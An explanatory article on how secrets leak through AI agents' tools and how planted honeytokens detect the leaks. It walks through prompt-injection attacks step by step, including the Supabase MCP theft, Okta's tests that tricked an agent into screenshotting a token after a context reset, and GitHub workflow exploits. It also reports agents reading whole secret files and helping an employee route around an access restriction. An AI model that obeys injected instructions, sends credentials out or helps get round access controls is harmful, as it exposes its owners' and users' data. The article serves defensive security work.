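# Leaks of credentials through AI agents' tools, and the honeytokens that detect them

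## How secrets reach an agent, and what a honeytoken is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls. Companies use agents to answer customers, search files and update databases, so the tools need access to private data. This data includes secrets, which are passwords, API keys, tokens and other values that grant access to something. An agent that can read a secret can also leak it, by mistake or because an outsider has tricked the model. One defence, much older than language models, is the honeytoken, a fake secret or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Defenders plant it so that its movement or use raises an alarm.

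### The agent loop

A language model only produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". To use a tool, it emits a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's software runs the operation and sends the output back as a tool result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for its models. The model's context is everything available to it at one moment (instructions, messages, tool results).

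Suppose a web-hosting company has a customer-support agent with two tools. `lookup_record` takes a customer number and returns that customer's row from the company database, and `send_reply` sends a message to whoever opened the ticket. A customer writes to ask why their bill went up.

1. The software sends the model a request with the company's instructions, a description of the two tools and the text of the ticket.
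2. The model answers with a tool call: `lookup_record`, customer number 4417.
3. The software logs in to the database with its own account and fetches the row.
4. The software sends the model a new request, which contains everything from before plus the row. The row is now in the context.
5. The model issues a call to `send_reply` with the text of an answer, and the software sends it. The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools.

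In step 3 the tool runs with its own privileges, not the customer's. The customer cannot query the database, but the agent's account may be able to read every row. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems by an American non-profit research organisation, has an entry on adversaries using an agent to collect data that a regular user could not reach directly.

Each new request in step 4 repeats the conversation so far, so the software resends whatever entered the context in the first round to the model in every later round, unless it trims the history.

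Some tools run on the provider's side instead. Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and some other tools itself, and usually passes their output to the model before the developer's software receives it. In those cases, the developer can't remove a secret or a hostile instruction before it reaches the model.

### Secrets in the data and secrets in the tools

Suppose an employee once pasted the customer's API token into the notes field of row 4417 while fixing a fault. The tool returned the whole row, so it returned the token too, although nobody had asked for it. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists document stores, code repositories, email, chat and note-taking apps as other places where an agent's tools may find credentials.

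The model doesn't need to see the password that `lookup_record` uses to log in to the database, since it receives only the tool's description and results, never its code. The password leaks when another tool, typically one that reads files, can open the place where it is stored. According to MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, that place is often a configuration file, because a file is more convenient than a proper vault.

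The customer's token gives access to one customer's account, but the database password may give access to every row from outside the agent, where limits on the agent's tools no longer apply. Narrowing what the tools return protects the token but not the password, which has to be kept out of the agent's reach altogether. One way to do this is with a credential broker, a component outside the model that attaches the secret to approved requests.

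### Prompt injection

The support agent's customer has been honest so far, but an attacker could use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker addresses the model, say by typing into the company's support chat, and indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads while working for someone else. An attacker's instructions in a support ticket are a direct injection if the agent is answering the ticket's author, and an indirect one if an employee has asked the agent to summarise the week's tickets. In the second case, the employee may never read the ticket that contains the instructions.

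Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own data and their users' data at risk.

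*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the name "prompt injection" gives engineers false hope by inviting a comparison with SQL injection. Developers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database engine separately from the command, so the engine never treats it as one. Language models have no equivalent, because the company's instructions, the ticket and the database row all become one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works on), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking which parts are data or by training the model to give instructions priority, but neither method creates a boundary that the software enforces.

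David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The support agent fits this description well. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because he doubts that anyone can remove the weakness entirely.

David C writes only that a complete fix may never come. Willison sees a "very good chance" that a model will obey an instruction it finds on a web page, but he gives no measurement, and he was writing about the models of June 2025. The argument would hold even if attacks succeeded much less often, because an attacker can send many tickets, each worded differently, and needs only one to work. Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 51%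 chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording probably resists similar ones, but a patient attacker also learns from the failures.

### The three conditions for theft

An attacker can use injected text to steal data only if the agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and an outgoing channel, meaning any action whose effect an outsider can see.

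The support agent meets all three conditions with two tools. `lookup_record` gives it access to the private data, the ticket is untrusted text, and `send_reply` lets it send information out. The agent is configured correctly, and it could hardly do its job if any of the three were missing.

Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Willison counts as an outgoing channel any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link that the agent shows to a user who then clicks it. He is especially worried about MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so one tool can supply the secret and another can send it out. A single connector can do both, as *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reports of a demonstration against a database product.

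When researchers reported such attacks on commercial assistants, the vendors mostly responded by closing the outgoing channel. This removes one of the three conditions, so the model may still obey the attacker but can't send the data out. The three conditions describe theft, but an agent can also leak a secret by mistake. For example, it might copy the token from the notes field into a reply to an honest customer, which requires no untrusted text.

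### Exfiltration through a tool call

Exfiltration means moving data to a place where an unauthorised party can read it. MITRE lists the agent version separately as AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE defines it as an adversary exploiting a tool that can write data. The sensitive information goes into the tool's input parameters, and a seemingly legitimate action sends it to an inbox, document or server that the adversary controls. For the support agent, the parameter is the text of the reply. MITRE's other examples include emails, edited documents, updates to customer records and generated images.

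In the simplest case, a prompt injection triggers an ordinary tool. MITRE's entry also covers tools that an attacker wrote or tampered with, including a poisoned tool that changes a legitimate tool's inputs or destination during normal use. With such a tool, the token could leak even if the ticket were harmless. MITRE created the entry in September 2025 and grades the technique "Realized". It grades its entries for harvesting credentials from ingested documents and from agent configuration "Demonstrated".

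A web-fetch tool doesn't write data in the usual sense, but it sends out whatever the model puts in the web address. A defender who lists only the tools marked "write" will miss it, so Willison's broader test is safer for an inventory.

A secret can also leave the company before any tool sends it anywhere. Step 4 of the loop sent row 4417, including the token, to the model, and unless the company runs the model on its own machines, the token went to the model's provider. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Under the terms in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible customers can arrange for OpenAI not to retain their prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request, but the token still reaches OpenAI.

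Sending a token to a provider under contract is very different from losing it to a thief. Still, a company that has promised customers that their tokens will stay in-house breaks that promise when the agent looks one up, whatever the reply contains. The company's own logs may hold another copy, since David C advises developers to consider recording the model's full input and output. This is good advice for investigating attacks, but following it saves the token to disk.

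### Honeytokens

Honeytokens came out of work on honeypots, decoy computers that exist only for intruders to attack. On 21 February 2003 Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a mailing list that decoys could also be accounts or documents, which he called honeytokens. This information should not cross the network, so anyone who detects it there knows something is wrong. The honeypot researcher Lance Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied the same day that the idea was new to him, and proposed giving each decoy document a unique tracking number that detectors could search for. By April Spitzner (2003), in *Honeytokens and detection*, suggested putting fake numbers in databases, because companies were taking weeks or months to notice that someone had stolen theirs.

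Spitzner popularised the word "honeytoken", but the updated version of his July 2003 paper (Symantec, 2003) credits Paes de Barros with coining it. The paper defines a honeytoken as a digital resource whose value lies in its unauthorised use. It can be a card number, a spreadsheet, a database entry or a login. The practice is older than the name. Spitzner mentions map-makers who were said to add bogus towns to catch competitors copying their maps.

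His best-known example is a hospital that adds a medical record for a patient called "John F. Kennedy". Hundreds of staff have legitimate access to the database, which may hold millions of records, and it is very hard to work out who may look at which one. No such patient exists, so nobody has a reason to open that record, and anyone who does is probably snooping.

Ten years later, *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the same idea to password files. A well-run system stores only a hash of each password, a one-way scramble, but someone who steals the file can guess passwords until one produces a matching hash. Juels and Rivest recommend storing twenty hashes per user, one for the real password and nineteen for decoys called honeywords. When someone logs in, the system sends the position of the matching hash to a separate machine, the "honeychecker", which stores only the position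 of each user's real password. If the two positions differ, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

If the scheme stores *k* passwords per user, one real and the rest equally plausible decoys, a thief who has cracked them all picks the real one with probability 1/*k* and sets off the alarm with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. For *k* = 20, those probabilities are 5% and 95%. If the decoys are less convincing and the best possible thief picks correctly with probability ε, each attempt still sets off the alarm with probability at least 1 − ε. Juels and Rivest consider even a 25% chance of detection useful, because someone exploiting a stolen file will try many accounts. With ten independent attempts, a 25% chance of detection on each gives a 94% chance of at least one alarm.

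For agents, too, a decoy has to be plausible, and the list of which items are decoys has to be stored where the thief cannot read it. For the support agent, this means the customer database cannot have a column that marks the fake customers.

### Why the signal is cleaner

A support agent normally looks up records and sends replies, and a theft through the agent uses the same two steps. Detection software therefore has to judge the content or pattern of otherwise normal calls, and at any threshold it will flag some honest sessions or miss some thefts. Searching the tickets for hostile wording has the same problem that David C raises against blocklists, which is that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

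A honeytoken removes most of that judgement. If the notes field of a fake customer holds a unique fake token, the software only has to check whether that string appears in a reply, however the attacker worded the request. Honest replies should almost never contain it. Spitzner, in *HoneyTokens*, contrasted an organisation's 5,000 alerts a day with the 5 or 10 that a honeypot might produce in the same environment. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

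The assumption that nobody should touch a honeytoken is less safe with an agent than in Spitzner's hospital example. Even there, he allowed that the person who opened a decoy might just be confused, and that defenders would need other evidence of intent. An agent compiling a harmless report on all recent customers will read the fake customer's record into its context along with the real ones, even if there is no attacker. A decoy in a tool result is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but finding it in an outgoing message or seeing someone try to log in with it is much stronger evidence. Paes de Barros's original wording, about information that flows where it should not, suits agents better than the hospital record does.

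The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm. The thief with a cracked password file has to choose among twenty candidates, only one of them real, so a random guess sets off the alarm 95% of the time. But an attacker who gets the support agent to fetch only customer 4417's record receives a real token and no fake ones, so no alarm goes off.

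## How secrets get out through an agent's tools

The hosting company's support agent is fictional, but researchers and victims have described leaks through real agents. Some are demonstrations, in which a researcher stages a theft to prove it can happen, and others are incidents, in which a company or developer exposed a real secret. Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products and so gain from alarming results, and few include the number of failed attempts. The reports are good evidence that a route exists, but only a weak guide to how often thieves use it.

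### A database tool

In 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated a theft through the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to an agent, and Supabase's lets the agent run whatever database queries the model writes.

In the scenario Willison quotes, a business keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database. One of its developers uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and has connected the agent to that database. The database has row-level security, a set of rules that limit which rows each account can see. These can, for example, restrict customers to their own tickets. But the agent logs in with an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from the rules.

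1. The attacker opens a support ticket. Its text includes instructions addressed to the agent in Cursor, and the database stores it like any other ticket.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent fetches them, which brings the attacker's text into the model's context.
4. The model obeys the text and issues a query for `integration_tokens`, a private table of secrets. Because `service_role` is exempt from the row-level rules, the database returns the contents.
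5. The model issues another query, which adds the tokens to the attacker's ticket as a new message.
6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

This is an indirect injection that meets all three of Willison's conditions. The privilege was the `service_role` account, the untrusted input was the ticket, and the outgoing channel was a database write. That channel is easy to overlook because the tokens never leave the database. They move from a private table to one the customer can see, so a monitor that checks for connections to unfamiliar servers would not detect the leak.

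Supabase replied two months later in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It said it knew of no reports of customers losing data through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said "remain[s] fully enforced", and explained that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. In its view, the weakness affects any tool or database connection that a language model can call repeatedly, whatever the protocol.

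Supabase and General Analysis agree more than their wording suggests. Row-level security applies account by account, so the database can enforce every rule correctly and still return the whole table to an account the rules don't cover. Supabase is right that the privilege matters more than the protocol, because the attack would work just as well if a developer replaced MCP with another connector and kept `service_role`.

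General Analysis used a server that Supabase describes as a default one, so the demonstration didn't depend on an exotic misconfiguration. By July 2025, however, Supabase's documentation recommended a read-only mode, which would have blocked the write in step 5. The reply's author first wanted to dispute the set-up, then accepted that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their live database and have no security team to stop them. Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them. It admits that these warnings and its other guardrails reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

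The lack of reported leaks is only mildly reassuring, because a business could suffer this theft and never connect it with the agent. Every query in the attack comes from an authorised account, and the most visible trace is a strange message in one ticket, which the attacker has no reason to report.

The developer had a chance to notice because, according to Supabase, most MCP clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call. Someone who wanted a list of tickets would have good reason to refuse a query on `integration_tokens`. But Supabase also warns that users tire of approving calls, and that the important part of a call may be off screen when they click.

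### Asking the agent for its key

General Analysis's attacker had to leave instructions in the data and wait for a developer to come across them, but someone who can talk to the agent directly may only need to ask it for secrets.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, lost a key this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server in Amazon's cloud and controlling them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. The app was vibe-coded, meaning that an AI model wrote the code and a human checked little of it, and it had a fail-open flaw: when the login check malfunctioned, the app let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the dashboard stayed open for several days.

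METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to language models or agents. The attacker then told an agent to reveal the API key it used to reach its model provider, and it did. The attacker also installed an SSH key, a login credential that let them return to the server later. They spent three weeks running models on METR's account. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the provider had given METR the credits for free.

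In this incident, the privilege was a working key on the same machine as the agent, the input was a message in the dashboard, and the outgoing channel was the agent's answer. Most defences against indirect injection would not have helped, because they try to stop the model from obeying text that it finds in data, and METR's attacker wrote where the owner normally gives orders. Only the login could have distinguished the attacker from the owner, and it was broken. METR could not have closed the outgoing channel either, because the agent has to answer its user to be useful.

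A more cautious model might have refused, but that probably would not have protected the key for long, because someone with full access to a server can search its files without an agent. METR does not say whether the attacker installed the SSH key through the agent or some other way.

The theft went on for three weeks because METR's ordinary work looks much like abuse. Its evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, and its staff had grown used to strange rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. The internal usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to everyone. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

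The stolen key gave access only to publicly available models. METR keeps its access to unreleased models and confidential data behind separate barriers, and the researcher had no rights to either. The investigation found nothing else missing. The damage would have been worse if the same server had held a more powerful key. This is one of the more credible accounts of a leak, because METR has no security product to sell and the report is embarrassing for it.

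In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) ran demonstrations on a similar set-up using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as Telegram. Its owner can choose which language model it uses. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, and their post recommends that companies manage agents with such software.

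In their most elaborate test, Kirk and Daly assumed that an owner had given OpenClaw access to the whole computer, including Keychain, Apple's password store, and that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models usually resist sending a token through a chat, so the testers had the agent display one on the computer's screen, which it accepted as the safer option. They then reset the agent, which erased the conversation from its context, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent a screenshot showing the token to Telegram.

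The privilege here was access to Keychain, the input was a message from a hijacked account, and the outgoing channel was an image in the chat. The model evaluated each request based on its current context, which after the reset no longer contained the fact that made the screenshot dangerous. A filter that searches outgoing text for tokens would also have missed this token, because it was sent as an image.

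In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of a helpdesk administrator, fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain and sent it to the attacker over Telegram. Keychain did not prompt for approval because the owner had previously clicked "always allow" for certain items. In a further test, the agent posted a Gmail account token in the chat on request, then immediately warned that the token was exposed and the user should revoke it.

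OpenClaw's design also puts secrets where the agent can find them. When Kirk and Daly told OpenClaw to set up a scheduled job on the social network X, it asked for the login details in the Telegram chat, which lacks end-to-end encryption. OpenClaw can also store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file, which the agent can read.

Many attempts failed. Agents running on Claude often recognised a hostile request, especially after several in a row, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. Another grew suspicious and wouldn't explain how it stored a session token until the testers reminded it that this was public information. Kirk and Daly give no success rates. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says the team "just started playing around with OpenClaw" and that tricking an agent takes long, slow work. METR's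 attacker seems to have had an easier time, but METR names neither the model nor the number of attempts, so the two accounts may not conflict. Okta's tests show that theft is possible with two models that are no longer Anthropic's newest, but they don't measure how likely a given attempt is to succeed.

### Steps that leak only in combination

Many companies let agents work with nobody watching. On GitHub, a platform for sharing code, such an agent can read a pull request (a proposed change to a project), review the code and post comments. Anyone can open a pull request on most public projects, so the agent reads text from strangers. The automated workflow that runs the agent also holds secrets, such as the key the agent needs to call its model.

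In July 2026 Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, described attacks on three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Novee builds agents that test other organisations' defences, so it has an interest in the subject too. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged worked in the vendors' own repositories (online project folders) with the vendors' default configurations. The attacks were demonstrations, but he ran them on live systems.

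An attacker opens a pull request whose description looks like a tidy bug report. The agent reads the description and takes commands from it, and the software that runs its tool calls approves them. The agent then posts the output in the same public thread. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets this way. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the researchers could also start the Anthropic attack from a GitHub issue, which is a public bug report, and steal credentials for both GitHub and Anthropic.

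The workflow held the privilege, a stranger wrote the input, and data left through a public comment. Prompt injection only delivered the instructions. In Meged's view, the real vulnerabilities lay in the surrounding software's rules for what to trust.

The software approves commands that look safe, which usually includes those that read a file without changing anything. It publishes the agent's output because a review agent is meant to publish comments. Each decision is reasonable, but neither includes a check for whether the comment contains what the command just read. A reviewer who considered the support agent's two tools one at a time could make the same mistake. A label such as "read-only" means that a tool doesn't change the data it reads, but it doesn't indicate where the result will go.

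The flaws at the other two vendors differed in detail. Google's agent failed to enforce a restriction when it ran a command, even though the operator had set the restriction and followed Google's advice for handling untrusted input. Google's advisory rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the top of the standard scale. With OpenAI's agent, one stage of a workflow could leave material in a shared folder that a later stage trusted. In all three products, Help Net Security reports, one component assessed safety and the next relied on that assessment without checking whether it was still valid.

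Anthropic patched each finding and paid Meged a bounty for it, but he also learned the new limits from each patch. By the last round he was recovering secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving log entries. Meged says that Anthropic runs dozens of checks in that pipeline and that each patch fixed the hole he had reported. But he argues that paying for one bug at a time encourages a vendor to consider the problem solved when the underlying design hasn't changed. He prefers Google's description of its fix as an "Update to the Trust Model".

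Meged has a commercial reason to say that patches aren't enough, and the only account of the last round is his. But Anthropic's patches and payments are good evidence that the individual findings were real, and eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic eventually gave the problem an official vulnerability number. Other organisations that use the same default workflows could also have been exposed. Meged advises them to trace every path by which an agent's output reaches a later stage with different privileges, and to check at each point whether something will publish the output, load it as configuration or pass it to a more powerful tool.

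### Over-broad reading

A secret can also escape when nobody is trying to steal it. NordLayer, a security company, found such an incident with its monitoring product, AI Scout. A quality-assurance engineer had asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions told the assistant to get an access token for GitLab, another code-sharing platform, from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the company's human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

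According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the assistant needed one value from a file but read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables (settings that the operating system makes available to programs), which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

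The privilege was the assistant's access to the engineer's files, the input was the project's own instructions, and the outgoing channel was the connection to the model provider. TechRadar does not report that an outsider obtained or used the passwords, so the incident is closer to the support agent sending row 4417 to its provider than to the theft at METR. The company still has to treat the passwords as exposed.

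File-reading tools usually return whole files, so nobody had to make an unusual decision for this to happen. A conventional program would also load the whole file, but it would use the GitLab token and leave the rest in the computer's memory, whereas an agent's software sends everything to the model. The assistant can't decide to ignore the passwords until it has read them, and by then the provider has received them.

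The assistant's apology didn't prevent a repeat. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says agents don't retain rules from one session to the next, and sometimes break a rule even after being told about it. But the project's instructions were present at the start of every session and directed the assistant back to the same file.

Those instructions can also leak secrets. Coding agents read a project's instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* warns that developers have started to put working credentials in these files, which puts the secrets in the agent's context without any tool call. Radware sells security products, but we don't have to trust it to accept the mechanism, because instruction files are meant to be loaded into the context.

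A weak model can make the problem much worse. In one of Okta's tests, Kirk and Daly asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a pie business's mock website. The agent ran on a small model whose makers had removed the usual restrictions. The agent's instructions described a credential store it could use, and it put the store's entire contents, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, into the email address box, even though the page contained no attack. Companies are unlikely to choose that model for serious work, so the test is weak evidence about mainstream products, but it shows how much damage an agent's mistake can do when the agent can send data out and read every credential.

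In NordLayer's other example, an employee wanted to get around a restriction. The company's MCP connection seemed to block an assistant from reading pages in Confluence, the company's internal documentation system. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. Nobody reported a theft, and the employee may only have wanted to save time, but the restriction on the MCP connection didn't prevent the employee from creating another connection.

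### Saved approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs most shell commands. This kind of human check might have stopped the Supabase attack, but the questions soon become tiresome, so Claude Code also offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". If the developer chooses it, Claude Code saves the approved command as a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder.

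When a developer chooses "Don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves the command to a file, including any password in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a command that fetches a project's closed issues and includes an access token. The developer only meant to approve a harmless request, but the saved rule now contains the token in plain text.

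A rule can also hold a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm test`. This pattern contains no secret, but it lets the agent run commands that the developer has never seen. Approving one exact command is stricter and normally more careful, but the rule then stores any password in that command, a risk the prompt doesn't mention.

The settings file should stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it sets git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore it. But Claude Code records that exclusion in the developer's personal git settings, not in the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that the exclusion doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that becomes a git project later, or a settings file that somebody has already committed (recorded in the project's history). In those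 cases the file can go to GitHub with the rest of the code, where anyone can read it if the project is public.

The privilege in this route was a credential that the agent used for legitimate work, the input was the developer's click, and the outgoing channel was an ordinary code upload. The upload may happen days or months after the click, by which time the developer may have forgotten both the command and the password in it.

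Three security companies that sell products or services addressing such leaks have counted the leaked secrets. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covers Lakera's search of npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* breaks down Apiiro's count, and Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) compares Apiiro's count with a later one by GitGuardian. The secrets belonged to real developers and companies, so the counts describe incidents, but none establishes how many keys thieves used.

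| Count | Where the company looked | What it found | Did the secrets work? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, April 2026 | About 46,500 npm packages, 428 of which included the settings file | 33 files with credentials | Lakera describes them as live | TechTalks |
| Apiiro, November 2026 | 104,185 copies of the file then public on GitHub | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files | Apiiro didn't test them; one owner confirmed a live key | iTnews |
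| Apiiro, wider count | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories | Apiiro didn't test them | iTnews |
| GitGuardian, November 2026 | Uploads to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 credentials in 23,276 projects | 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them | Infobae |

Headlines about the settings file use the figure of 2,539 secrets, but the file in its current public form accounts for only 1,379 of them. GitGuardian's total is much larger mainly because it covers almost two years of uploads, including files that developers have since removed. About 17% of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian found them. At the same rate, about 237 of Apiiro's 1,379 would work, but this is only a rough guess because the two companies used different methods.

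None of the counts measures the risk for a typical user of Claude Code. About 1.1% of the files that Apiiro examined held a secret, compared with roughly one in 13 of the files that Lakera found in npm packages. Both companies could see only files that had already become public, so neither could count the developers whose files stayed private.

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets Apiiro found gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys. The service-role keys belong to the same kind of account that the agent used in General Analysis's demonstration. Anyone who finds one on GitHub may be able to read the whole database without tricking an agent. Apiiro also found 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected, and one file held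 the owner's password for the database of a medical-records app.

Anthropic and the security companies disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code excludes the file when it creates it, so developers must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 instances and, according to Infobae, found that every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes. This is strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show who uploaded them. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, the commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author, so the agent probably took part in committing the secret in about half the cases.

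Cherny's explanation also doesn't account for the known gaps in the exclusion. A developer who moves a project to a second computer can upload the file without having created it by hand. Users had reported the problem since August 2025, according to iTnews. Apiiro reproduced it with Anthropic's current models and concluded that Claude Code causes it, not the model. Cherny accepted that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands, and said his team was looking for ways to prevent the leaks. He recommended Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't require developers to maintain a list of permitted commands, but agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur there.

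GitGuardian counted 12,535 of these leaks in April 2026 and 959 in October, a fall of 92%. It doesn't know what caused the fall and says that Anthropic would have to answer that. News coverage can't explain it, because the coverage came later, in November.

Cherny also pointed developers to secret scanners, programs that search code for credentials. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and another scanner, TruffleHog, flagged 643, but both missed 215. Scanners look for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix that a provider puts on its keys or a long random string. A password chosen by a person can be an ordinary word in the middle of a command, with nothing to mark it as secret. Any filter that searches an agent's outgoing messages for secrets will have the same difficulty, unless it has been given the exact values to look for.

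Other agents and files have similar problems. Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, in the notes agents keep as memory, and in the auto-approval settings of Microsoft's code editor. These files are a risk even on a private laptop, because malware already searches developers' machines for credentials. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through npm packages, ran TruffleHog on its victims' files to find credentials.

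Deleting an exposed file doesn't undo the leak, because git keeps old versions and other people may have copied the project. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from these files in public software packages on Docker Hub, a service that distributes ready-to-run programs. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single package. The owner has to revoke the credential and issue a new one, which requires knowing that it leaked.

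## Testing an agent for leaks with planted secrets

The owner of a leaked credential may not learn of the leak for weeks, or ever. A company can look for leaks before an attacker does by planting a fake secret where its agent can reach it, giving the agent work to do, and checking where the secret turns up. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* describes one version of this test. It is the manual for a commercial tool that tests agents for data theft and remote code execution (RCE).

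### The procedure

A run is one task from start to finish. For the hosting company's support agent, the test goes like this:

1. Make a new fake secret for the run. A unique value can't match anything else in the logs, and an inert one opens nothing if it escapes. The tester keeps the list of values where the agent can't read it.
2. Put the fake secret in a field the task doesn't need. If the ticket is about a bill, the notes field of a customer record will do.
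3. Run ordinary tasks with no attack in them.
4. Run the tasks again with an attacker's instruction in an untrusted input. Each input needs its own runs: the ticket, an attachment, any part of the record that customers can edit.
5. Search every tool result, every argument of every tool call and every reply for the fake secret.

The system needs a reset between runs, because an agent that copies a fake secret into a ticket in one run may otherwise come across it in the next. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on reasoning agents, every run began in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment.

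The choice of record in step 2 changes what the test measures. `lookup_record` returns whole rows, so a fake token in customer 4417's notes enters the context every time the agent looks up that customer. This tests whether the model leaks a secret that is already in its context. A fake token in an invented customer's notes enters the context only if the agent looks up a record that the ticket doesn't require, so it also tests for unnecessary lookups. Both placements are useful, but an average of their results is meaningless because they measure different things.

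Step 3 is needed before the attacks because agents also leak data unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes tests in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The card mentions no planted attacks in these tasks, but it reports a data-exfiltration rate of 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered Sol's rate to 8.8%, but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so everyday rates are probably lower.

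A test that finds no leak means little if the agent could never have reached the fake secret. In *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026), the planted credentials triggered no alerts in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files that held them. A tester can rule this out by calling the tools by hand to fetch the fake secret and send it to a test inbox, then confirming that the search in step 5 finds both events.

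### Read, repeated or sent

The search can find the fake secret in three kinds of place, and the tester should count each outcome separately:

- The agent read the secret if it appears in a tool result.
- The agent repeated the secret if it appears in an answer to the person the agent is working for.
- The agent sent the secret out if it appears in a tool call whose effect an outsider can see.

When an employee asks the support agent to answer a ticket, the agent can repeat the secret in its report to the employee or send it to the customer through `send_reply`. If the customer is chatting with the agent directly, the agent's reply is both the report and the message to the customer. The tester should count a secret in that reply as sent, because the recipient is outside the company.

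Dreadnode's example code returns one score, which is 1 if the fake secret left through the agent's output or reached the tester's server. A score of 1 proves a leak, but the company can't tell from it whether to narrow what the tool returns or restrict where messages can go.

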